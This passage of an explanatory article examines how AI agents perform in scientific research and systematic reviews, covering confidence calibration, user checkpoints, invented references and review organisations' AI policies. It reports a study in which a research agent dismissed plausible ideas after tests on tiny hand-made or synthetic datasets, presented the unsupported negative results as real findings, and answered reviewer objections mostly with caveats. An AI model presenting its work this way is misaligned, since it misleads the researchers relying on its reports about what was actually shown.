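The trial measured speed but didn't score whether the reproductions were correct, because the researchers had no verified results other than those in the papers. The five participants also co-wrote the paper reporting the trial. And rerunning code is easier to check than weighing evidence, because a person can compare the new number with the published one.

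In separate tests with known answers, Nadgir and colleagues asked agents running five OpenAI models how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a user with time to recheck only the least confident results would catch few more mistakes than by rechecking at random.

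### Handing over a whole research question

Some researchers may want to delegate an entire project and judge only the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so that an agent couldn't copy the findings from the web. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, and $3,000 for calls to the model, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

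The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small datasets it had assembled by hand or generated artificially. It presented the negative results as real findings, although the tests were too small to support them. It also used less than half of its budget for model calls.

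The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems the authors later raised and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A user in this position might learn more from the AI reviews than from the finished paper.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. No second human team attempted the same questions in six days, so it's unclear how harshly the authors would have judged other people's work. But inadequate data is a fault whatever method a reviewer prefers, and the agent's own AI reviewers had also objected. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail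 at open-ended research, and several stronger models have appeared since.

The authors could recognise the failures because they had spent months on the questions. Someone who delegates a question they haven't studied would find it harder to tell an unsupported negative result from a real one.

### Whether users check

Developers often respond to this problem by requiring a person to approve the system's work. CoSLR, a research prototype for systematic reviews, stops at three points: the user has to approve the search, choose the papers and validate the final report. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked 63 people to try it for about 15 minutes. Most were students or researchers in software engineering. Afterwards, the participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high):

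| Rating | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 22 | 34.9% |
| 4 or 5 | 22 | 34.9% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants would accept the system's output unchecked. The question they asked doesn't quite show that, because a person can trust a summary and still check it before publishing. Whether the trust was misplaced also depends on how accurate the summaries were, which the study didn't measure. The result is still worrying, because after 15 minutes nobody had completed a review or had much chance to see the system fail.

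People who trusted the system more also expected it to save them more time (a rank correlation of 0.30). The survey let them choose only a saving of under 25%, 25% to 50%, or over 50%, so nobody could answer that the system would save no time or make their work take longer. Islam and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the answers partly as a sign of general enthusiasm for AI.

One suggestion is to add stricter checkpoints where mistakes matter most, such as making the user open a cited source before approving a conclusion. Developers could also log which sources users open and for how long. These logs would be better evidence of whether people check sources than asking them.

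Even people who intend to check an AI's work may not keep up with it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach et al., 2026) describes teams that had to write an empirical paper with access to Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The teams produced material faster than they could evaluate it together, and working with the AI in private sessions made it harder for members to reach a shared understanding. The study was a pilot, and teams without AI can also fail to keep up under a deadline.

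Invented references in published papers are evidence of whether authors check what they cite, since anyone who looks one up will find that it doesn't exist. In the biomedical audit described earlier, about one in 277 papers from early 2026 contained an invented reference that the authors, peer reviewers and editors had all failed to catch.

This rate can't show how many authors skip the check, because that also depends on how often their tools invent references. Suppose some authors take 40 references from a model and check none of them. If the model invents 1% of its references, the chance that such a paper contains at least one is:

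1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

A rate of one in 277 would then mean that about 1% of all papers were written this way. If the model invents only 0.1% of references, the chance that a paper contains a fake one falls to 3.9%, and the same rate would mean about 9% of papers. As tools invent fewer references, counting the fake ones will become a worse way to measure unchecked use. Other errors will remain, such as citing a real paper that doesn't support the claim, and a reader can find these only by opening the source.

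### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools may lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. A scientist may think she understands something deeply because a model has explained it clearly. She may believe she is considering every plausible hypothesis when she is considering only those that can be tested with AI tools. And she may think a tool is objective, although it reflects the data and decisions that went into it. They also warn that if most scientists adopt the same tools, research may narrow to the questions and methods that suit those tools.

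They warn about what could happen but did not test it. The British comparison gives a hint of the first illusion. Reviewers found that the AI-assisted draft tended to present each insight in isolation, while the human-only review explained how the studies' conclusions related to one another. The researcher without AI had spent more than twice as long analysing the papers and may have understood them better, although the two people may also have differed in ability.

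People who work without AI make mistakes too, and don't always know it. In the reproducibility trial, even the human-only teams missed most of the known errors. Single reviewers miss about 13% of relevant studies when they screen abstracts. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. Someone who has read 20 out of a thousand papers on a subject can also overestimate how well she knows it.

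The reply is right that human review isn't a safe default and that the fair comparison is with what people do unaided, but it doesn't address the worry about everyone using the same tools. Suppose 50 teams review related questions, and each has a 20% chance of missing an important trial. If they work independently, about ten will miss it, and the other reviews will show that those ten are incomplete. If they all rely on one model that has a 20% chance of missing it, the average error rate is the same, but there is a 20% chance that every team misses the trial and nobody notices.

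Researchers could test for the first illusion by randomly assigning people to review a set of studies with or without AI. They would then take the tool away and ask everyone why the studies disagree and which result they would trust most. Each person would also predict their own score. If AI users predicted higher scores than the others but did no better, the AI would have raised their confidence without improving their understanding.

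### What review organisations require

Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence reviews (the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) allow reviewers to use AI under conditions. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) set these out in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*:

- The authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings.
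- They have to show that the tool is sound and suits their particular review, and should make this case when they plan the review.
- People have to oversee the tool's use.
- The authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, how biased it is or how certain the evidence is. They don't generally have to report help with spelling or grammar.

The report should give the tool's name and version, the date and purpose of its use, the evidence that it works, its limitations, and any financial interest the authors have in it. The organisations also ask developers to publish full evaluations of their tools.

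Flemyng and colleagues don't assume that adding AI lowers standards. They suggest that AI could act as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where one person often screens all the abstracts. Suppose the person misses 13% of relevant studies, the AI misses 10%, and the team drops a study only when both reject it. If their errors are independent, the team will miss 1.3%. If the AI misses only studies that the person also misses, the team will still miss 10%. The benefit depends on how much their errors overlap, which an evaluation of the AI alone can't show.

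*Human, AI, or Both?*, a conference abstract, compares the screening of 4,252 records by two people, by a person working with AI, and by AI alone. It concludes that AI can reduce reviewers' workload but should not replace them, and that AI-assisted screening still needs better sensitivity.

The four organisations set no minimum accuracy. They tell authors to read evaluations critically and, if in doubt, to try the tool on part of their own review first. Such pilots matter because Lai and colleagues found that published evaluations almost never report locking their test data. But a convincing pilot takes a lot of work. By the rule given earlier for spot checks, a tool has to find all of 100 eligible studies before reviewers can rule out a miss rate above about 3%. In the bronchiolitis project, where 155 of 5,893 records were eligible, people would have to screen about 3,800 records to find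 that many, leaving only about a third of the screening for the tool. The statement allows authors to justify a tool by citing its well-documented use in a similar review, so they may not have to repeat this work every time.
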